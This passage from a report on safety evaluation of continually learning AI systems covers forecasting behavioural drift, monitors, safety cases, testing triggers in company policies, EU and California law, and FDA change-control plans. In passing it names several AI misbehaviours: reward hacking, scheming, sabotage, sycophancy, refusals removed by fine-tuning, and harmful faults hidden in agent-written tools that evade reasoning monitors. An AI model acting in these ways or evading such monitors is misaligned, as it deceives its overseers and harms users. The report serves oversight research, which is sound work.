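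Forecasting is less developed than mapping. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that predicts a language model's behaviour as evidence accumulates in its context. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports a method for predicting the side effects of fine-tuning in advance. Training on harmless instructions raised the unsafe rate of Qwen3-14B from 40.75% to 44.85%, whereas the method had predicted 52.10%. The predicted increase was almost three times the actual one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a predictor of future reward hacking with an AUC of 0.82. These last two methods apply to training that a developer controls, which is easier to predict than months of learning from an unknown customer.

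### When similar copies diverge

Forecasting works only if similar states develop in similar ways. In a chaotic system, the distance d between two nearly identical states grows roughly as

d(t) = d(0)e^(λt)

where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. This is why weather forecasts fail beyond a couple of weeks even though meteorologists know the governing equations well. Suppose the refusal rates of two copies differ by 0.1 percentage points and the gap doubles every ten sessions. It will reach five points after about 56 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 33 sessions.

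*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) looked for this behaviour in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers made tiny changes to the numbers that encoded a prompt and ran the model at temperature zero. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical text for a while, then differed by one token and quickly diverged. This would be a problem for a monitor, because identical answers can hide a difference that matters later, as with the six copies at session 100. But the differences grew in jumps, and the researchers couldn't obtain a robust overall exponent. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists one such exponent as still unmeasured in language models.

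Runs of an AI system can diverge in text without diverging in behaviour. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software tasks. Runs with identical settings often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, even at temperature zero. Yet when the whole benchmark was repeated ten times, an agent's best and worst scores differed by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A forecaster might therefore predict an agent's average success rate fairly well without being able to predict any one run.

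That is encouraging for profiles, which are averages over many inputs. But these agents didn't carry lessons from one task to the next. A system with lasting memory could save a chance difference from one run in its notes, and those notes could influence hundreds of later runs.

### Endpoints that the sandbox misses

An attractor is a state, or group of states, that a system moves towards from anywhere in a surrounding region, called its basin. A system can have several. For example, an assistant whose early notes recommend caution may follow them, succeed, and write more like them. Another copy may start with notes that recommend speed and reinforce those instead. If every simulated user encouraged caution, the developer would find one safe endpoint and miss the other. Testing can miss an attractor in this way even if the system isn't chaotic and every path within a basin is easy to predict.

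In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its answers moved towards a style and content characteristic of that model. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended with comparable style and content. When different models debated, they drew each other away from their usual endpoints, though unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

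The study covered only 20 turns and measured how similar the texts were, not how safe they were. It still suggests a problem for sandboxes in which one language model plays all the simulated users. The endpoints may be peculiar to that pairing, and real customers may lead the system to different ones.

Both obstacles make it easier to demonstrate a danger than to exclude one. One pair of diverging copies demonstrates sensitivity, and one path to an unsafe state shows that the state can be reached, but no finite set of safe paths can prove that an unsafe one doesn't exist. Large samples can still put an upper bound on the probability of harm under the simulated pattern of use, as with the 300 office copies. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who can search for the rare sequence that causes harm.

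Chen and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in repairs. Testers need only one successful path to establish an attack, but they must check the places where the harmful influence could become active again to show that a system has recovered. Chen and colleagues found little research that tests agents after learning resumes. A sandbox would suit this work because evaluators could repair a copy of the agent, let it continue learning, and see whether the problem returns.

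### Designing systems that are easier to predict

Developers might avoid some of these problems by choosing a different learning mechanism. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together when they receive the same input:

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − y‖, with ρ < 1

Here x and y are two possible states and F is the update. If ρ is 0.9, fifty updates leave at most about 0.5% of the original difference between the states. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states that a contracting system whose update rule doesn't change over time has exactly one equilibrium, which it approaches from every starting point. Such a system would avoid both obstacles.

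Contraction makes a system predictable but not necessarily safe. The single equilibrium could be an assistant that never refuses, and even careful safety training before release wouldn't change that outcome. Contraction also makes the effects of old experience fade, which defeats part of the purpose of long-term learning.

The condition is also hard to meet when a model influences its own training data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier result that each retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the previous one, so the model converges if this factor is below 1. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and γ is the loss function's minimum curvature. With β = 3 and γ = 1, the factor is 0.6 if ε is 0.2, so retraining settles down.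 If ε is 0.5, the factor is 1.5 and convergence is no longer guaranteed. The result requires a loss shaped like a single bowl, which large neural networks don't have. Gao and colleagues also found that confidence regions can be much too narrow if they ignore errors carried over from earlier rounds. A monitor that forecasts several updates ahead would need to account for these errors.

Gated learning is easier to apply to current systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a version in which the system stops accumulating experience once it reaches the horizon of reliable prediction. The developer in the invented example might clear the assistant's notes every 100 sessions. Another kind of gate tests each update before accepting it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried this on simulated robot skills in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. Their gate blocked all 12 deliberately damaged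 updates, but it also rejected 22.5% of the sound ones.

At a gate, chance failures can easily look like damage from an update. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), accepted memory updates broke 9.5% of the tasks that an agent had previously solved at every attempt. Rerunning the agent without an update broke 25.9%. The gate selected updates partly by their results on these tasks, so the lower figure doesn't show that updating made the agent more reliable. Because tasks can break without any update, a provider should repeat a failed test before blaming the update.

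A circuit breaker pauses learning, or restores an earlier state, when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable or the system approaches an unmapped region. This works only if the problem is detected in time. When Qin and colleagues deployed the 12 damaged updates, their rollback detector caught nine. Rollback also can't recall an e-mail that the assistant has already sent.

The system's objectives also affect how it changes. An agent rewarded for curiosity will explore more of the states it could reach, but it may be more sensitive to small differences. One that tries to minimise surprise should be steadier but may settle into a state it can't easily leave.

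Legible memory gives a monitor more evidence to inspect. In the SEABench experiments, a monitor that read the written reasoning of the model Kimi K2.5 stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs when the assistant had changed its instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, and its reasoning could look harmless because the fault was in the tool. Monitors therefore need to inspect the code an agent writes as well as its notes and reasoning.

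### Objections

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect existing output filters to remain useful for clearly harmful outputs, but to miss new abilities and tendencies or catch them too late. This answers the objection that filters are sufficient because they block harmful answers however the system came to produce them. The privacy failures in SEABench support their view. The same medical detail may belong in a message to a doctor but not in one to an employer, so a filter that reads only the message can't tell whether it is safe.

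Others argue that nobody can test open-ended agents thoroughly, because users can build new kinds of agent around any model. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept the difficulty but reply that studying trajectories is part of the solution. This is persuasive for products that a developer assembles itself, such as a chatbot with a particular memory system, but less so for a model sold through an API, because the developer may not know what memory or tools a customer has added. The customer would then have to do some of the testing.

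A third view is that evaluators can reuse the tests from traditional online learning, in which a system learns a series of well-defined tasks and takes a full set of tests after each one. Pacchiardi and colleagues say this is impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user, because there are too many tasks and too many copies of the system to test. Reusing these tests is more practical when all users share one updated model. Cursor, for instance, could add a fixed set of safety tests to its checks on each new checkpoint, without forecasting anything.

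## Building a safety argument for a system that changes

A developer has to explain why its tests, forecasts and monitors justify releasing a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear companies have long written such cases, and AI developers have begun to publish similar documents.

### The parts of a safety case

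*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of a safety case. The objectives are the top-level claims, such as "this system poses no unacceptable risk". The evidence includes test results and expert reviews. The arguments are the reasons the evidence supports the claims. The scope is the context in which all this holds, including who can use the system and with what safeguards. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

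A safety case therefore includes more than test results. If a model solved 12% of a set of hacking challenges, the case must also include an argument that 12% is low enough.

### Where the premise sits

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument, which holds that a model lacks the skill to cause a certain harm even without safeguards. In simplified form, each claim rests on the one below it:

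1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure.
3. It can't reach the apprentice level on practice hacking challenges.
4. Evaluators made a thorough effort to draw out its abilities, and it scored below that level.

Claim 3 supports claim 2 through what Goemans and colleagues call substitution, in which a claim about one thing stands in for a claim about something similar. This step needs a side-claim that the challenges and test conditions represent the real world. The frozen-model premise also substitutes the tested checkpoint for the system in use, but the template includes no side-claim for it. The template does require a protocol for revising the case when circumstances change, but its example is a change in the threats from attackers.

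In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the full argument is:

1. In state z(0,0), the system scored below the apprentice level.
2. The challenges and test conditions represent real attacks.
3. Therefore, a system in state z(0,0) can't give a non-expert this help.
4. Every state z(s,t) that users meet while the case is in force either equals z(0,0) or keeps the same inability.
5. Therefore, the system can't give a non-expert this help in use.

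Line 4 is the frozen-model premise. Once the developer writes it down, a reviewer can ask what supports it. The developer could try to prove that the system hasn't changed, or that the inability persists despite the changes. Otherwise the developer has to replace line 4 with a more modest claim, based on repeated tests or on monitoring.

### Forbidding or detecting change

The simplest claim is that the system in use is in the same state as the one tested. To support it, a developer can lock the version and record a hash of the weights, system prompt and tool settings. Almost any change to these files changes the hash, so the server can refuse to run anything that doesn't match. The developer also has to switch memory off or reset it after every session.

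This fails if something outside the hashed files changes, as happened with Claude's infrastructure bugs in 2025. Many companies that build products on someone else's model also can't use it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier may update the model without the product's owner having any control.

A claim that a model is unable to do something can become false even if the model never changes, because people find better prompts and build better tools around the model. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case therefore includes margins for one year of expected progress in prompting and supporting software, and for extra training that uses more than 10% of the original pre-training computation. Once progress exceeds these margins, the developer must write a new case.

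### Showing that the property survives every permitted change

A developer that wants to allow some changes can claim that the property holds after each of them. If the permitted changes are few, evaluators can test them all. Five system prompts and four sets of tools, for example, make twenty combinations. Anthropic does something similar in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes separate alignment assessments for a version with reduced refusals and for Claude Gov, a version based on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

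Nobody can list every possible weight update, so the developer needs a general argument that the property will survive them. Bakman's theorem rules out basing that argument only on the model's answers to questions. The evidence has to include the weights, the update rule and how sensitive the model's behaviour is to both.

In his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article, Barez suggests drift bounds, which would keep a model within a measurable distance of its tested state and trigger new tests if it went further. He also suggests separating the components that encode safe behaviour from those that learn. He describes neither idea as fully developed.

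A drift bound fails if it limits only the size of each update. If each update may move the model by 1% of the distance known to be safe, a hundred updates in the same direction could use up the whole distance. At one update every five hours, that would take about three weeks. The developer therefore has to measure the model's total distance from the tested checkpoint. Even then, a short distance in weight space can mean a large change in behaviour, as in the model with two weights. For language models that keep learning, a drift bound is the most attractive of the four approaches and the hardest to support with evidence.

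### Testing again at defined triggers

A more modest claim is that the property held at the latest test and none of the changes on an agreed list has happened since. The evidence is the list, a complete log of changes, and dated test results for each version. The claim fails if an important change is missing from the list, if users get a new version before its tests finish, or if the tests miss damage to the property.

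Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for this kind of argument. Its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support it, the developer shows that the update followed a formal procedure, that safety scores are not significantly worse than the previous version's, and that measurements from use stay within preset limits. The developer also provides records of who approved the update.

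The comparison of scores is the weak point. If a model gave 10 harmful answers to 500 requests before an update and 20 afterwards, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The update would pass even though it may have doubled the rate of harmful answers. It would be better to make the developer show that any loss of safety is smaller than a stated margin, as Lee and colleagues do in another pattern. A small test would then count against the update, since it couldn't rule out a large loss. The update should also be compared with a fixed reference version, not just the previous one.

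### Relying on monitoring and rollback

A developer who relies on monitoring and rollback accepts that the property may fail in use, but claims that the operator will notice and restore a tested version before serious harm occurs. To support this claim, the developer needs to know how often and how quickly the monitor catches deliberately planted failures, and how long a rehearsed rollback takes.

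Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring to catch new kinds of cyberattack, which nobody can test for in advance. They ask for evidence that the developer would detect such attacks, revise the case and, if necessary, take the system offline quickly. They also name two defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail: harm may happen faster than the developer can respond, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. A promise to restore last week's version is easier to believe, because that costs much less than withdrawing the product.

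Two software failures show how little time there can be to roll back a faulty change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. A rollback after an hour would have been too late. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Developers who release a model's weights openly cannot roll back the release at all.

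Monitoring suits harms that build up slowly or can be reversed, such as a drift towards flattery. It is a poor main defence against a model that might explain how to make a biological weapon, because one answer could be enough to enable an attack.

### A year of frequent updates

An update every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor reports, would make 1,752 updates a year. Suppose that each has a 0.1% chance of breaking a certain safety property, independently of the others. The chance of at least one break in a year is then

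1 − 0.999^1752 ≈ 83%

If tests catch 90% of breaks before release, the chance that an update causes a break that the tests miss is 0.01%, and the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 16%. Lowering the yearly chance to 1% would require tests that catch about 99.4% of breaks.

| Updates | Share of breaks that tests catch | Chance that a break reaches users within a year |
|---|---|---|
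| Every five hours | None | 83% |
| Every five hours | 90% | 16% |
| Daily | 90% | 3.6% |
| Weekly | 90% | 0.5% |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real product. The last two rows also depend on a weekly update being no riskier than a five-hourly one, although it may contain far more training. Updates probably don't fail independently either, because a faulty reward can push every update in the same direction, and a test that misses a kind of damage once will probably miss it again. A property can also wear away gradually without any one update breaking it.

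The number of trials needed depends on a different rate, how often a given checkpoint fails per request. To show with 95% confidence that a checkpoint fails on fewer than one request in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a checkpoint that failed at exactly that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. Repeating the full test for every update would take about 5.3 million trials a year.

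Insisting on a perfect score would also block many good updates. A checkpoint that failed on one request in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the standard allows, would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The developer would have to either reject about 450 good updates a year or run larger tests that allow a few failures.

The developer could instead run 300 trials on each update and 3,000 once a week. This takes about 680,000 trials a year, or 13% of the number needed to run 3,000 on every update. But 300 trials without a failure can rule out only a failure rate above 1%, so between weekly tests the developer can make only this weaker claim.

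Monitoring limits how long a failure lasts. With tests that catch 90% of breaks, an average of 0.175 breaks a year would reach users. If the operator took ten days to find and reverse each one, users would face a broken system for an average of 1.75 days a year. If the operator took an hour, the average would be about ten minutes a year.

### Combining the approaches

A real safety argument would use different approaches for different parts of the system. The table shows an invented coding assistant whose developer claims that it refuses to write malware. Its weights change every five hours, and it keeps notes about each customer.

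| Part that can change | Support for the claim | What suspends the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software, filters and tools | Hashes of the approved files | Any mismatch |
| System prompt | Full tests of all six approved versions | Use of any other version |
| Stored notes | Trajectory evidence from simulated use over 100 sessions, after which the system clears the notes | A kind of use that the simulation left out |
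| Weights | 300 trials per update and 3,000 a week, compared with a fixed reference version | A failure rate above the limit |
| The whole system | Monitoring, with a tested checkpoint ready to restore | A serious incident, or a rollback that takes too long |

The parts may interact. New weights could work badly with old notes even if each passed its own tests, so the weekly test should use random combinations of prompts, notes and current weights.

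The layers of protection could also all miss the same new kind of request if the developer built the short test, the weekly test and the monitor from the same collection of malware requests. Multiplying their separate miss rates would then make the system look much safer than it is. The developer could reduce this risk by having different people build the monitor and the tests from different data.

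### Dynamic safety cases and performance indicators

Someone has to keep this evidence connected to the claims it supports. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers of advanced AI would revise systematically throughout a system's life. Lee and colleagues describe the proposal as linking claims to live measurements through "checkable safety arguments" and safety performance indicators, and as partly automating the revisions. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a cyber-related case.

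The indicators come from other industries. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains their role in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. An indicator consists of a measurement, a threshold and a claim that depends on the measurement meeting the threshold. For the invented assistant, the measurement could be the refusal rate in the latest short test and the threshold 99%. If the rate fell below 99%, software could mark the claim as unsupported, along with every broader claim that relies on it.

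Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as confirmed cases of malware written by the assistant. Leading indicators are meant to give earlier warning. Examples might be the number of times a car's fail-safe activates unexpectedly, or a rise in the share of borderline requests that the assistant answers. UL 4600 doesn't allow a manufacturer to rely on lagging indicators alone. When an indicator for vehicles crosses its threshold, responses range from driving more slowly to grounding the whole fleet.

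An indicator above its threshold doesn't prove that the claim is true, because the claim can fail in ways the indicator doesn't measure. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest further indicators to check the first ones, including one that would record every loss that occurred without earlier warning. A developer that found such a loss would know its measurements had a gap, even after fixing the immediate problem.

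UL 4600 also requires manufacturers to link each measurement to the version it came from and to consider whether an update calls for new indicators. These requirements matter for systems that change often, because a month of good data from old checkpoints is weak evidence that the current one is safe, and a program that counts refusals may miscount them if the model starts to phrase them differently.

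*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a related practice called continuous recertification, in which monitoring leads to updated evidence and a new safety evaluation when conditions change. One of its examples is a programme that monitors medical-imaging AI across several healthcare facilities.

Cars and scanners are easier to monitor than general-purpose assistants. A manufacturer will usually learn of a crash, and doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right. If an assistant helps someone write malware, the damage happens elsewhere and the provider may never hear about it. Developers of AI systems therefore have to rely more on leading indicators, which are harder to validate.

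### Whether published cases say when they expire

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend. The company argues that a model must be both very stealthy and aware of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini isn't capable enough. The case applies to "immediate successors" within four months. A product updated every five hours would change nearly 600 times in that period.

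Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed the case from outside the company, call this limit informal because nothing measurable determines when it ends. They point out that developers are working to give models better planning and awareness, which are useful in products but undermine the argument. The case also leaves unclear whether "the model" includes long-term memory and tools, and what happens when the model is updated. The reviewers recommend that a case name the versions, settings and levels of ability it covers, along with the events that require a new assessment, which could include a model update, a jump in test scores or a wider release.

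Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model poses a very low risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Part of the argument is that Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without signs of dangerous goals. Anthropic states that this reasoning can't cover all its future models, because it requires experience with a similar model that is not dramatically less capable and has shown no significant warning signs.

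According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report also lists claims that must stay true for its assessment to cover other near-future models. The list is close to an expiry condition for the assessment, and more useful than an expiry date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would add the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's.

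METR agreed that the risk was very low but was less convinced by the comparison with Opus 4.5. It thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for the older model's behaviour to be strongly reassuring. It would also have been less confident without the weeks of public use since release with no major incident, evidence that wouldn't automatically apply to a later version.

Anthropic has since updated its assessments frequently. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and revised it three days later. One correction clarified that a hostile test had covered only a key component of the monitoring system. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on how the model affects the analysis in the latest risk report. New editions of the risk report appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic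 details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Regular publication helps, but reports also need expiry conditions, so that if a model changes a week after a report appears, readers know whether the change voids the conclusions.

### The risk of paperwork

Critics of safety cases have long argued that they give false assurance, because a good case is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Continuous updating could make the problem worse, because staff might spend their time keeping hundreds of indicators within their limits without checking whether the argument still makes sense.

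Expert review can't keep pace with frequent updates either. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's case needed about four person-months for one round. Reviewing 1,752 updates the same way would take more than 580 person-years.

Defenders can reply that only the measurements need to change with every update. Software can check hashes, run tests and compare the results with thresholds, while experts revisit the argument when a trigger occurs, an indicator fails or an incident reveals a gap. Templates can reduce the work of documentation. This arrangement seems workable, but it depends heavily on the choice of triggers and thresholds, so outsiders should review those first.

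Automated safety cases can still give false assurance. A dynamic safety case built on the automated tests that OpenAI ran before the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have supported releasing it.

Barrett and colleagues say a safety case helps only if an organisation uses it to understand risks rather than as a compliance document. They advise reviewers to look for evidence of this. One useful sign would be a record of updates that the company delayed or reversed because the evidence no longer supported a claim in the safety case. If a company released 1,752 updates in a year without stopping any, a reviewer should ask whether its thresholds could ever stop one.

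## Which changes require new testing under company policies and law

A safety case can list the changes that would invalidate it, but a developer usually tests again because a company policy or law requires it. Each rule has a trigger that makes new tests or reports compulsory. Most triggers depend on capability, computing power or elapsed time, so a gradual decline in refusals may not set them off. It also matters whether the rule compares a model with the previous version or with the last fully tested version.

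### Anthropic's clock and its replacement

Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff checked whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms
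- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other work to draw out the model's abilities

A designated company officer could also order a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

The second condition used calendar time because Anthropic had no good measure of how much fine-tuning adds to a model's abilities. Time is a crude measure, but using it prevented a long series of small updates from postponing the next full assessment indefinitely. Small gains also counted cumulatively, because each model was compared with the last one that had been fully assessed.

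The testing interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains that one round of evaluations finished three days late, and that the company extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Under the shorter deadline, teams had been prioritizing frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

The company dropped both numbers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released to the public and some that it uses only internally, and includes evaluations of their capabilities and alignment. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant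 risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

Anthropic decides what counts as significant. A released model that became less likely to refuse dangerous requests, but no more capable, wouldn't require a separate analysis. The next Risk Report should cover the change, but a report may describe models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may appear six months later. A change made just after the first report's cut-off could therefore go unreported for about seven months.

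The policy does limit changes to safeguards. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. This would cover the removal of a filter more clearly than a gradual change in the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

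### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework as a "living document". That first version called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no such number. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include:

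- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights
- an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

When a deployment qualifies, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, for example by outside experts. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release.

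OpenAI's trigger for new testing of incremental updates is somewhat circular, since the company has to measure an update's capabilities to find out whether the gain is unexpectedly large. Automated tests that take little effort to run reduce this problem. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of them, which OpenAI built because it can now improve models more often and sometimes without a major new training run.

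The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to a footnote, fine-tuned, distilled or quantized versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered this framework, because flattery isn't one of the tracked capabilities.

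In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the threshold in further evaluations. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would move the trigger from release to training, so the rule would apply throughout the life of a product that never stops learning from its users. A rule triggered by release might apply to such a product only once. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put the proposal into practice.

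Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has changed in a similar way. In the first version, published in May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead calls for a further risk assessment when an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. An updated model that performs equally well but refuses less often might meet neither condition.

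### The European Union

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks were a foundation for frontier AI regulation, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, with the high-risk rules starting later.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

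Article 43 also covers systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool plans to retrain it every month and keep the difference in error rates between men and women below two percentage points. Retraining within that plan needs no new assessment. Using the tool to choose whom to dismiss would need one, because its purpose would have changed. A slow, unplanned drift that made the tool discriminatory would also require a new assessment, but only monitoring would reveal it.

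Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a provider's later development of a model is part of the same model's life cycle, so an update doesn't end the provider's existing duties. Another company that modifies the model may become a provider itself. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that exceeds it takes on a provider's duties for its modification.

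This threshold spares small businesses a lot of work, but it is a poor guide to safety. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, someone retraining all its weights would need about five trillion more to reach the one-third threshold. In the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Ten examples of 200 tokens each, repeated five times, come to 10,000 tokens, or one 500-millionth of the threshold.

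The Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, has a broader trigger. Its safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. A provider that signs this chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models, explaining why its risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident, or a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

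Because the Code includes propensities, it covers a model becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests, even if it has gained no new skill. The provider must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company's practices fit the Code and California's law, adopts this requirement (OpenAI, 2026). These conditions resemble the expiry conditions of a good safety case. However, the word "materially" leaves much to the provider's judgement, and a provider can't act on a change it hasn't measured.

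### California and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

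The law requires each large developer to explain, in its published safety framework, how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, so a company can choose a criterion that suits its product, but it could also choose one that its frequent updates never meet.

Under SB 53, a model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. Many small training runs can therefore add up to bring a model under the law. Once a model is covered, the law has no similar rule for adding up small changes in its behaviour.

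On 3 December, the White House set dates for implementing its voluntary accord of September 2026. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates don't determine how long an auditor's findings stay valid. An audit of a company's procedures could remain useful after a model update if the procedures include testing every update, whereas an audit of one checkpoint would become outdated much sooner. The January standards could require auditors to specify which changes void their findings.

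### Change control for medical devices

Medical regulators have the most developed rules on which changes require new testing. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve some future changes in advance, including changes to software that uses AI, through a predetermined change control plan.

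1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining method, the performance tests, the scores the new version must reach, and how the update will get to users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
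5. After authorisation, the manufacturer makes a planned change and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails, the manufacturer must not release it under the plan.
6. A change outside the plan goes back through the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

One example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law created a formal process, and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan. In one supporting study, eight nurses with no expertise in ultrasound used the software to take standard heart images, and five cardiologists judged their quality. A manufacturer can specify this kind of test in advance and repeat it after retraining the software.

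The rules also prevent a series of small changes from adding up to a large one without review. FDA guidance tells manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version in their most recent clearance, not just with the previous version. Similarly, a company that seeks approval for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, not with a version changed under a plan.

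This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. Caption Guidance has one purpose, and cardiologists can agree on what a usable image is. Nobody can list every use of a chatbot or set a passing score for each. But a developer could write a plan covering a limited set of dangerous abilities and requests the model must refuse, and commit in advance to the scores that would block an update.

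### Many small updates

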